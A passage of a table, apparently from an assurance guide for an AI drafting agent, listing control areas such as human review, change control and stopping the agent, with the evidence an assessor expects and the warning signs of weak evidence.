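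| Search recall | Test cases that people labelled without seeing the agent's results | The company has checked only whether the citations are real |
| Human review | Catch rates for planted errors, and the time reviewers have for each draft | The evidence consists of training certificates and signatures |
| Failure tests | Records of the expired approval, interrupted commit and revoked user tests | Staff explain what should happen but have never tried it |
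| Audit trail | The full history of the report that the assessor chose | Staff need the vendor's help to find out which records the agent read |
| Change control | Dated versions of the model, prompt, index and rules, with the retest for each change | The running version differs from the one in the validation report |
| Supplier changes | The contract terms, the latest change notice and the company's assessment of it | Staff learn about model changes when the drafts start to look different |
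| Stopping the agent | A record of a drill that shows how long it took and how work continued | Nobody on shift knows who can block the agent |
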